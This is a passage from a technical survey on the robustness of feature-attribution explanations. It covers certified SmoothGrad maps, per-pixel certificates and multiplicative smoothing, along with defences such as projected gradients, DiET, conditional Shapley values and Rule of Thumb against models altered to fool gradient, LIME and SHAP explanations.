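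The right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. User studies cited in the POE paper found that people audit a model for compliance better with faithful explanations and reason better about "what if" questions with robust ones. For detecting bias, the paper cites one study that favours smooth explanations over faithful ones and another that favours faithful explanations even if they are more complex.

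A user who puts faithfulness first still has to choose how to measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this choice needs reasons from outside the mathematics, including what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules governing its disclosure and the purpose of disclosure. Its case study is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for generating notices that explain the bank's adverse decisions to customers. If such a notice should tell rejected applicants what to change, a measure based on realistic changes in income or debt is more relevant than one based on infinitesimal changes.

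## Certified attribution maps for ImageNet classifiers

Most of the evidence for the defences so far comes from tests, which cover only the manipulations that someone tried. A certificate is a proof that, for a particular image, no input change below a stated size can alter the explanation beyond a stated limit.

The distance from an input to the nearest ReLU kink and the curvature bounds both guarantee that an attribution map is stable under small input changes, but the distance is usually tiny and the bounds are too loose to be useful. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the input gives better guarantees because it limits how fast the map can change with the input, regardless of the network's weights.

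### A guaranteed overlap of the top pixels

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) certifies a modified version of SmoothGrad called Sparsified SmoothGrad. The method computes the absolute values of the gradient on many noisy copies of the image, sets the largest values on each copy (say, the top 10%) to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the results across copies. A pixel's score is therefore the share of copies on which its value was among the largest.

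Such a share can't change abruptly. Let $p(x)$ be a pixel's score under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, averaged over infinitely many copies, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Levine and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(p(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(p(x))\big|\le\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}.$$

If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies of $x$ and of $x+\delta$ come from almost the same distribution, so the marks must be similar on average.

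In the worst case, one pixel's score falls and another's rises, each by the most the bound allows. With $\sigma=0.2$ and a change of length 0.03, a pixel with a score of 0.60 is certain to keep a higher score than every pixel that started below 0.48.

To guarantee that at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$, the $i$-th highest score has to be safely ahead of the $(2K-i)$-th. For example, if $K=10$ and $i=8$, the eighth pixel has to be safely ahead of the twelfth. If fewer than eight of the original top ten stayed, at least three pixels from outside it would enter, and at least one of them would have ranked thirteenth or lower. That pixel would have to overtake one of the original top eight, which the gap rules out.

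In practice, the scores are estimates from a finite sample. SmoothGrad typically uses 50 noisy copies. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and for all their estimates to be accurate at once with 95% probability, the margin of error with 50 copies is 0.395. On a scale from 0 to 1, two scores would have to be at least 0.79 apart for the certificate to separate them. Levine and colleagues therefore use 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031. In the example above, the score of 0.60 is then certain to rank above only scores up to 0.42, instead of 0.48.

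Ordinary SmoothGrad's guarantees stayed close to zero even with extra samples, probably because dividing all values by the largest one pushes most scores towards 0 and leaves tiny gaps between them. Results for a relaxed variant of Sparsified SmoothGrad support this explanation. The variant keeps intermediate values instead of only 0s and 1s, and its guarantees were also nearly useless until the researchers clipped the top 1% of values to 1.

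A second theorem applies to individual pixels. Suppose the method marks the top 10% of pixels on each copy, and a given pixel is marked on at least half of the copies. With the settings above, that pixel's score can't fall below the equivalent of 0.32. The average score across all pixels is 0.1, so at most 31% of them can score above 0.32. The pixel is therefore certain to stay in the top 31%.

Levine and colleagues computed overlap guarantees for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet images, covering image changes of length up to 0.03. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about a fiftieth of a grey level.

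A map's certificate can be a poor guide to how well the map withstands attacks. In their attacks on CIFAR-10 maps, the relaxed variant was about as robust as Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, although the best guarantee for Quadratic SmoothGrad on ImageNet was an overlap of 0.00023. A certificate is only a lower limit, so a poor one doesn't show that a map is easy to manipulate. Maps can also do better under attack without having a certificate. On MNIST, training the network against changes in its gradient raised the overlap under attack from 57% to more than 80%, but didn't guarantee that a better attack would fail.

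Later certificates for whole maps use other measures of similarity. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* draws the noise uniformly from a ball around the image and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the original and manipulated maps. The formula for this minimum can also give the largest change to the image that preserves a required similarity, or the smallest ball that achieves it. The guarantee applies to gradient-based attributions whose values have a known upper limit.

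### Certifying each pixel separately

A guaranteed overlap of 60% leaves open which 60% of the pixels will stay. Anani and colleagues therefore certify a label for each pixel and draw the labels as a map:

1. Compute the attribution map, then label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the others "unimportant".
2. Repeat this on many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
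3. Keep a pixel's label if its probability under the noise exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is at least 0.5.
4. Abstain on all other pixels and draw them in grey.

The labels that survive hold for every input change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

This follows from the inequality above. If a label's probability $p$ is above $\tau$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)>\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. A change shorter than $R$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by less than $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ stays positive. The label's probability therefore stays above 1/2, and it remains the more common of the two.

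An attacker within the radius can make the procedure abstain on a certified pixel, which turns it grey, but can't reverse its label. Anani and colleagues state a stronger result, that the procedure's output for these pixels stays the same. That isn't quite right, because the label's probability can fall below $\tau$. Suppose a pixel is labelled "important" whenever a certain input value is positive. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.101. At an input value of 0.102, the label has a probability of 0.752 and is certified. Lowering the input by 0.05, about half the radius, reduces the probability to 0.64, so the procedure abstains.

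They describe their method as the first to certify individual pixels. The second theorem of Levine and colleagues also certified individual important pixels, but it didn't certify unimportant ones or produce a map.

### What a radius of 0.17 allows

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.674$ and the radius is about 0.17. For a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can spend this budget in different ways:

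| Values changed | Largest change to each |
|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 0.11 grey levels |
| About 1,800 | 1 grey level |
| 1 | 43 grey levels |

The guarantee covers all of these changes and every other change of the same length. But ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, and changing every value by one level produces a change of length 1.5, nine times the radius. Slight shifts and recolourings are even further outside the radius.

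Increasing $\sigma$ enlarges the radius but makes the noisy images harder to explain. Even with $\sigma=0.25$, a typical noise vector has a length of 97, which is 575 times the radius. A pixel is certified only if it keeps its label on most of these very noisy images, even though the guarantee covers only images that look identical to the original. An abstention is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could change the label.

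Increasing $\tau$ enlarges the radius without adding noise, but it takes more samples. Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies and allowed an error probability of 0.001. At $\tau=0.95$, no method certified any pixels, because 100 copies are too few. A label whose true probability is only 0.95 appears on all 100 with probability $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, which is more than the allowed error. Certifying a single pixel takes at least 135 copies, or 346 if the allowed error is divided equally among all 50,176 pixels.

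### Twelve methods on five classifiers

Anani and colleagues certified the maps of 12 attribution methods on ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 ImageNet images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence. They mostly set $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, which gives a radius of 0.10. They computed each map both for the input pixels and for the network's last spatial layer, whose coarse grid they enlarged to the image's size.

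They measured robustness by the share of pixels with a certified label. To measure localisation, they put four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explained the classifier's output for one of the classes. The score is the share of the pixels certified as important that lie in the correct quarter, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Pixels certified, input | Localisation, input | Localisation, last layer |
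|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | about 0% | best of the backpropagation methods | about 25% |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0% | third of the five backpropagation methods | good |
| Grad-CAM | few | no better than chance | best, except on ViT-B/16 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | second most | nearly perfect at $K=10$% | good |
| RISE | most | nearly perfect at $K=10$% | good |

The ranking of the backpropagation methods is for a radius of 0.10. Layer-wise relevance propagation has no entry for the transformer because the researchers had no direct way to extend it to that architecture.

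The plain gradient localises well at the input, but this means little because it certifies almost no pixels there. A method that certifies only three pixels as important scores 100% for localisation if all three lie in the correct quarter. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient has one of the highest shares of certified pixels, but its map is an almost constant grid pattern that doesn't depend on where the object is.

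The share of certified pixels is also informative only for a suitable $K$. If a method ranked pixels at random on every noisy copy, each pixel would be unimportant with a probability of 0.9 at $K=10$%. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so with enough samples the procedure would certify the whole map as unimportant. At $K=30$% the probability would be only 0.7, and the procedure would abstain everywhere. The result for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients is therefore most informative at $K=30$%, where the procedure certified almost no pixels on any of the five classifiers.

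Anani and colleagues attribute this failure to the methods' dependence on input magnitude. That could explain the failure of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which multiply by the input, but not that of the plain gradient. Unstable derivatives are a more plausible common cause. Layer-wise relevance propagation also runs backwards through the network, but the version in this comparison passes credit through most convolutional layers only along positive contributions, unlike the version that reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks.

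To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the certified important pixels, starting with the smallest $K$, and recorded the classifier's confidence. With input-layer maps on ResNet-18, confidence fell fastest for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation and slowest for Grad-CAM. The test favours methods with many certified pixels, because each step deletes all the pixels certified at that $K$. With last-layer maps, the first deletion changed the predicted class for most methods. Even deleting the plain gradient's uninformative grid pattern caused a steep drop, probably because a grid of deleted pixels disrupts the image wherever the object is.

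RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best balance across all three measures. RISE also performed well on the transformer, where Grad-CAM and similar methods did poorly. Grad-CAM at the last layer is a reasonable alternative for convolutional networks. It localises well, but its maps are coarse.

### A certificate for any attribution method

The proof assumes only that the attribution method turns an image into a set of labels. Gaussian averaging makes the labels' probabilities smooth, just as it makes a nearest-neighbour classifier smooth enough to have a useful gradient. Certification requires no Hessian, no limit on the weights and no retraining. It is model-agnostic, although computing a gradient-based map still requires a differentiable model.

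This generality also allows valid certificates for uninformative maps. The gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so all features tie for the top rank. If the software always breaks ties the same way, the labels don't change under noise, and the procedure certifies the entire map even though it contains no information about the tree.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) therefore proposes certifying faithfulness as well as robustness, with a lower limit on faithfulness and an upper limit on instability. Its guarantees are statistical and hold only while new data remain sufficiently similar to the calibration data. The system abstains when data fall far outside that range. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends stability guarantees to explanations that identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It warns that people could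 mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

The certificate also applies to the labels from the noisy copies, not to the original map. The certificate discards the order of pixels within the top $K$%, although overlaying the maps for several values of $K$ recovers some of that order. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a fish's eye at $K=5$% and the whole fish at $K=50$%.

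Computing time depends mainly on the attribution method inside the certificate. A certified gradient map needs 100 forward and backward passes, one pair for each noisy copy of the image. RISE uses 6,000 random masks for each map, so 100 copies take 600,000 runs of the classifier. RISE certifies the most pixels at the input, but it is very slow, and its maps are coarse because it enlarges its masks from a 6 × 6 grid.

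### Guarantees that the prediction survives added features

A different kind of certificate concerns the model's prediction when only the features selected by the explanation are visible. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example in which a vision transformer recognises a goldfish in a photograph, and still does so when only the 25% of image patches with the highest SHAP scores are visible. Revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

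Xue and colleagues call an explanation *incrementally stable* with radius $r$ if adding any $r$ or fewer features leaves the predicted class unchanged. They divide each image into 64 patches. If the explanation contains 16 of them, there are $2^{48}$ ways to add patches from the remaining 48, about 281 trillion, which is too many to check.

Their solution, *multiplicative smoothing*, keeps each visible feature with probability $\lambda$, hides it otherwise, and averages the classifier's outputs over many such random masks. Suppose two selections differ in $m$ features. The random masks can reveal this difference only if at least one of the $m$ features survives, which has a probability of at most $\lambda m$. All outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the averaged outputs differ by at most $\lambda m$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged probabilities of the two leading classes, the prediction can't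 change until the gap between them closes. This gives the radius

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

With $p_1-p_2=0.6$ and $\lambda=1/8$, the radius is 2.4, so adding any two patches does not change the prediction. Even with complete confidence, the limit would be four patches. At $\lambda=1/8$, the classifier receives an average of two of the explanation's 16 patches at a time.

Gaussian noise would not work here because it turns a hidden value of 0 into a nonzero value, which can reveal features meant to be hidden in the explanation.

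Computing the exact average takes only 64 runs of the classifier. The proof requires each feature to survive with probability $\lambda$, but the features don't have to be independent. Xue and colleagues give every feature a fixed random offset and move all the offsets together through 64 positions, which produces 64 masks. Running the classifier once on each mask gives the average with no sampling error.

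Smoothing can reduce accuracy. The two-condition lending rule outputs 1 only if both features are visible and above their thresholds. After smoothing, its output for an approved applicant is $\lambda^2$, or 0.25 at $\lambda=1/2$, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject that applicant. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on partly hidden inputs to limit such losses. The vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost little accuracy, but ResNet-50 lost much more. The guarantee is also conservative. In a search for added patches that would change the prediction, the prediction often stayed the same even after up to half the image was added to the explanation.

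Formal verification aims at stronger guarantees. *FAME* (2026) looks for *abductive explanations*, sets of features that fix the prediction even if all other features vary within a stated range. It notes that on ImageNet, the regions in which a prediction is provably safe may span only a few pixels, even for robustly trained networks. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) offers a more specific guarantee by finding pixels that can change within a stated range without turning one chosen class into another, such as a 7 into a 9.

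Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, weaken the requirement instead. Their *soft stability* is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. It can be estimated for any classifier by trying $N$ random additions. To estimate it within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

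$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, that is 1,060 runs, regardless of the number of features.

They also describe a shortcut for certifying "hard" stability. If 90 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 99% confidence at most 5% of all additions would change it. This is useful, but with 49 of 196 patches selected, there are 529,544 ways to add up to three others. More than 26,000 of them could still change the prediction, and an attacker would look for those. Like a test with random noise, the result guarantees how an explanation holds up on average, but not in the worst case.

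Jin and colleagues also tested milder smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5. It generally made predictions more stable and reduced accuracy only slightly, although multiplicative smoothing offers almost no worst-case guarantee at these settings. They explain the effect by proving that smoothing multiplies an interaction among $m$ features by $\lambda^m$, so interactions among more features shrink more.

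On the vision models, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher soft stability than those from Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four beat a random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart. The advantage of LIME and SHAP on images is unsurprising because both choose features by hiding parts of the input and observing the output, and the test works the same way.

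## Altered models: defences for gradients and for LIME and SHAP

Certificates assume a fixed model, so they do not protect an auditor if the model's owner has replaced it with one whose explanations mislead. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) show how to alter a network so that its gradients mislead while its predictions on real data barely change. LIME and SHAP do not need gradients, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how to alter a model so that both methods hide the feature behind its decisions.

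Both weaknesses arise because accuracy tests use realistic inputs, which lie on the data manifold. A gradient also includes slopes in directions in which real inputs never vary, and LIME and SHAP query combinations that never occur, such as an applicant with a high income who pays no tax. The model's behaviour there affects the explanation but not the measured accuracy. Anders and colleagues used 30 directions to describe how MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images vary around a given image. These images have 784 pixels, so no accuracy test covers the other 754 directions.

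Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair explanation methods or train better models. An auditor who suspects the model's owner of manipulation has fewer options, because the owner controls the training. The auditor can only change how the explanation method uses the model, or retune a copy and explain the copy.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Suppose a lender's model uses income $x_1$ and tax $x_2$, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. All real applicants then lie on the line $x_2=0.4\,x_1$. Consider two models:

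$$f(x)=x_1,\qquad g(x)=2.5\,x_2.$$

The two models give every real applicant the same score, but their gradients are $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,2.5)$, so one explanation attributes the score only to income and the other only to tax. Many other models also give the same scores on the line but have very different gradients.

Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. Here the data vary in the direction $u=(1,\,0.4)/\sqrt{1.16}$, and the projected gradients are

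$$(u\cdot\nabla f)\,u=(u\cdot\nabla g)\,u=\frac{1}{1.16}\,(1,\,0.4)\approx(0.86,\,0.34).$$

The two explanations are now identical. This has to happen, because two models with the same outputs along a line also have the same slope along it. With more features, the data vary in several directions $q_1,\dots,q_m$ of length 1, perpendicular to one another, and the projected gradient is

$$P\,\nabla f(x),\qquad P=\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i\,q_i^\top.$$

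Low curvature does not help in this example. Both models are linear, so their Hessians are zero and each model's gradient explanation is the same at every input. A curvature penalty limits how much one model's gradient changes between inputs, but it does not limit the difference between two models' gradients.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the defence with a credit model that also uses gender, coded as 1 or −1. They simulated the applicants because the licences of two real credit datasets did not let them publish the results. The original model has weight 0.9 on gender, 0.1 on income and 0 on tax. It has a projected gradient of about $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$, as does every other linear model that gives the simulated applicants the same scores, so gender remains the highest-ranked feature.

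### Estimating the directions for images

For images, nobody knows the directions in advance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues took an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface through them. This failed on CIFAR-10 because an image's nearest neighbours were different pictures rather than slight variations of it, so Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each class instead. An autoencoder compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them, and the derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the code show how realistic images vary. This step took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe it as expensive and challenging for ImageNet.

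Without projection, the altered networks produced maps that closely resembled a picture of the number 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). Anders and colleagues report a change in accuracy of about 0.2%, which is reasonable for the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%. A single altered network produced misleading maps for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at once, so comparing these three methods would not have exposed the manipulation.

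With projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked similar again. Anders and colleagues also ran an adaptive test by altering the networks to manipulate the projected maps directly. These were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary maps, and on Fashion-MNIST this remained true when the alteration put more than twice as much weight on the explanation.

The defence is not perfect in practice because its proof requires the two models to agree on the whole data manifold, but a test compares them only at individual data points. Suppose two models agree at two points a distance $h$ apart, but their slopes differ by $s$ at one of them. The difference in slope must reach zero somewhere between the points, so the second derivative of the difference must exceed $s/h$ in magnitude somewhere. With $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, it must exceed 10. Low curvature therefore helps along the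 data, and an auditor with access to the network could combine a curvature check with projection.

The proof also requires the exact directions along the data. Suppose the correct slope along the data is 1 and the slope perpendicular to it is 100. If the estimated direction is wrong by one degree, the projected gradient has length 2.7 instead of 1, and most of it comes from the perpendicular slope. Small errors matter because the accuracy test does not limit how steep the model is away from the data.

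Integrated Gradients has a further problem because its path from a black image to a photograph passes through unrealistic images, which have no data directions to project onto. Anders and colleagues use the directions at the photograph for the entire path and report that this works better in their experiments, but the proof does not cover this choice.

### Retuning the network to ignore the background

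Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, avoid estimating directions. They look for the smallest part of an image that is enough for the prediction. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace with a plain colour $q$, drawn from around the dataset's average. The attribution is the mask with the fewest ones that satisfies

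$$\mathbb E_q\,\big\|f\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot q\big)-f(x)\big\|_1\le\epsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

An ordinary network may react unpredictably to half-erased images, which are also unrealistic. Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) therefore alternates between shrinking the masks and retuning a copy of the network so that its outputs on the masked images match those on the full images and also match the original network's outputs. Training thus constrains how the copy responds to masked images.

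Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on ResNet-18 networks that they had altered using Heo and colleagues' method. They used two datasets in which they knew the relevant pixels. "Hard MNIST" places a digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and noise as distractions. The other dataset consists of chest X-rays, and they added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image. Moving this patch to the pneumonia images reduced the original network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which shows that the network relied entirely on the patch.

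The table shows the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the relevant ones, measured as their intersection divided by their union, so 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad is a gradient method that also uses the network's bias terms.

| Method | Hard MNIST, original | Hard MNIST, altered | X-rays, original | X-rays, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
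| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |

DiET hardly changed on Hard MNIST and kept about three quarters of its overlap on the X-rays. The alteration targeted only the plain gradient, but it also damaged Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on Hard MNIST. Its effect on these three methods is hard to judge from the X-ray results, because all three had already missed the patch on the original network. The networks were not altered to mislead DiET itself, so the test was not adaptive.

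DiET explains a retuned copy of the network, which is usually a disadvantage but can help when the network has been altered. The copy has to match the altered network only on the data, so it can lose the misleading gradients. On full images, the copies made the same predictions as the altered networks 97% to 100% of the time. But this agreement does not prove that a copy uses the same pixels as the deployed network.

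The method requires the network's weights and its training images, though the images may be easier to replace. In a test on an unaltered Hard MNIST network, Bhalla and colleagues retuned with 1,500 unlabelled images that the network had not trained on. With 95% of the pixels masked, accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 96.6% when they used the full training set.

### Sampling closer to the data

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so there are none to project. They can be defended by choosing more realistic queries instead. In the tax example, an explanation method that lowers an applicant's income could also lower their tax to match. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja propose this approach in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021), whose title refers to cars that behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. They draw the queries from a data generator,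 a model that produces artificial examples resembling the training data.

The choice of generator affects the error, and the effect varies by dataset. In one comparison using a support vector machine, the mean absolute error on recidivism data was 0.02 with a generator based on an autoencoder and 0.12 with one based on radial basis functions. On the Ionosphere dataset, the autoencoder generator had the higher error, 0.06 against 0.03. These figures do not measure resistance to deception.

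In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) list three other methods that reduce the effect of altered models by changing the queries. Neighborhood SHAP takes its reference values from similar data points. EMaP perturbs inputs in a way that better preserves the shape of the data. CLIME restricts LIME's queries with rules that an expert writes by hand, and works only for discrete data.

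Their own measurements suggest that moderately realistic queries help but are not enough. A classifier they trained to separate real inputs from an explanation method's queries was right 99% of the time for LIME and 71% to 85% of the time for SHAP, compared with 50% for guessing. On German credit data, the model altered to deceive SHAP made the decisions its owner wanted for only 83% of real applicants, compared with 100% for the model altered to deceive LIME. Even so, the alteration halved how well SHAP's explanations matched the features behind the decisions.

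### Conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values do not depend on a model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. They keep Lundberg and Lee's original definition of $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$. This expectation averages only over realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all of them have the same $v$ and therefore the same Shapley values. The usual approximation loses this protection because it treats the features as independent.

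For the income model $f=x_1$, let $\mu$ be the average income. If either income or tax is known, the expected output is already $x_1$, because each determines the other. If neither is known, it is $\mu$. Both features therefore get

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\,(x_1-\mu).$$

The tax model $g=2.5\,x_2$ gets the same scores. With independent filling-in, all the credit goes to income for $f$ and to tax for $g$.

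The drawback of this protection is that tax gets half the credit even though $f$ ignores it. That would mislead a developer looking for a bug, but an auditor might welcome it. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and postcodes predict ethnicity, conditional Shapley values can give ethnicity some of the credit and so alert the auditor to indirect discrimination.

The average is also hard to estimate because it requires the distribution of the missing features for every set of known ones. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rule of Thumb* that estimating this distribution is harder than training the classifier and often impractical. The exact average is immune to changes in the model away from the data, but an estimate may not be, because if it allows unrealistic combinations of features, the model's unchecked outputs enter the average again.

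### Checking the answers to the queries

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the explanation method's queries but check whether the model answers them consistently with its decisions on real data. The auditor collects real inputs, records the model's decisions on them, and finds the 15 closest to each query. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same decision as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest with a different one. The score is

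$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

If no neighbour has a given decision, the distance for that decision counts as infinite. The score is therefore 1 if all 15 neighbours agree with the query and 0 if none do. Between these extremes, the score doesn't depend on how many neighbours agree, so it can be odd. For example, if 14 neighbours agree, the farthest of them at distance 1, and the other disagrees at distance 0.1, the score is 0.09.

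To detect an altered model, Carmichael and Scheirer measure how much lower the scores are for the queries than for real inputs. They tested this method on three datasets: COMPAS, on the risk that defendants in Florida will reoffend; German Credit; and Communities and Crime, on violent crime rates in US communities. The altered models based their real decisions on race, gender or a community's racial composition, but steered explanations towards one or two irrelevant features, called decoys here.

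| Dataset | Explanation | Unaltered model | Altered, one decoy | Altered, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | not tested |
| German Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

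The detection results are much more convincing for SHAP than for LIME. For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates all the altered models from the unaltered ones. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the scores' standard deviation over ten runs (0.01 or 0.02). An auditor also has to choose the threshold in advance, without a certified honest version of the model for comparison.

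An auditor can also use these scores to repair explanations, by discarding queries with low scores, drawing new ones, and computing LIME or SHAP from the resulting set. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the resulting rankings matched the features behind the real decisions. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, the match was 0.31 for the unaltered model, 0.10 for the altered one and 0.31 after the repair. For SHAP on German Credit, the figures were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.27. The repair worked less well for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where the sensitive feature ranked second more often but did not rank first more often. On the unaltered model for the same dataset, the repair lowered the match from 0.21 to 0.16.

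The check can also flag honest answers. For example, the lending rule requires both income and savings above 0.5. If all real applicants have equal income and savings, a query with income 1 and savings 0.4 is closest, in straight-line distance, to real applicants with about 0.7 of each. The rule approves them but correctly rejects the query, so the score is 0. The models in the experiments used rules based on one feature each, which makes such conflicts less likely than in practice.

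The defence needs only the model's decisions, not its probabilities, and its scores hardly got worse on COMPAS when the auditor used 10% of the data. But realistic inputs can be expensive to collect. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test the defence against model owners who deceive only occasionally, a tactic that earlier work on image explanations found difficult to detect.

### Rule of Thumb: using only recorded decisions

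Rawal and colleagues published a method in August 2026 that sends the model no queries at all. It uses recorded inputs and outputs to measure how much each feature value helps to predict what the model will do. For every set $J$ of known features, it approximates the model $C$ by

$$C(x)\approx F\Big(\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)+G\Big).$$

$G$ is the prediction when no features are known, and $F$ is a sigmoid for classification or the identity for regression. The term $f_j(x_j)$ is the attribution for feature $j$. Fitting the formula for every set of features would be too slow, so the algorithm hides random features during training. It fits one formula for the whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a new one for each prediction.

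Rawal and colleagues tested the method on altered models for the same three datasets. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first. Each Rule of Thumb column covers the same models as the column to its left.

| Dataset and decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
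| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

When Rule of Thumb failed, it ranked another real feature first, never a decoy. This follows from its design, because the method never uses unrealistic inputs, so a model's behaviour on them cannot influence it. The task was also easy because, on real data, each model's decision depended almost entirely on one feature, which an additive formula can capture well.

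With more complicated rules, Rule of Thumb can miss conditions that determine the decision. Suppose a model approves an applicant if exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition holds independently for half of all applicants. Together the two conditions determine every decision, but knowing only one does not help to predict the decision, and an additive formula cannot represent their combined effect. Rule of Thumb therefore gives both conditions a score of zero.

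Correlated features can also distort the scores. For the income model $f=x_1$, suppose the method is given each feature half the time and fits its scores by minimising the squared error. Income and tax then each get two thirds of the difference between the applicant's income and the average, although the model ignores tax. The scores sum to four thirds of that difference, so they also violate completeness.

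This may affect the paper's audit of Amazon's product rankings, which used data journalists had collected from the website. Rule of Thumb assigned high importance to whether Amazon owned the brand and whether Amazon sold the product. Rawal and colleagues treat the second result as a new sign that Amazon may favour itself. But Amazon presumably sells most of its own brands, so the seller could score highly just because it helps to predict whether Amazon owns the brand.

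The method suits auditors who cannot run the model. According to Rawal and colleagues, Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act gives regulators access to a high-risk system's datasets but not normally the right to test the system on new inputs. These auditors still have to make sure that the records are complete and show the decisions people actually received.

### What the auditor has to know about the data

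| Defence | Access to the model | Knowledge of the data | If that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradients | gradients | directions in which inputs vary | unchecked slopes enter the map |
| DiET | weights | typical images for retuning | the copy may rely on other pixels than the model does |
| Realistic sampling | outputs | a generator of realistic inputs | queries leave the data again |
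| Conditional Shapley values | outputs | distribution of missing features given known ones | unchecked outputs enter the average |
| Query checking | decisions | a sample of real inputs | false alarms and missed deception |
| Rule of Thumb | recorded outputs | a representative sample | scores describe a different population |

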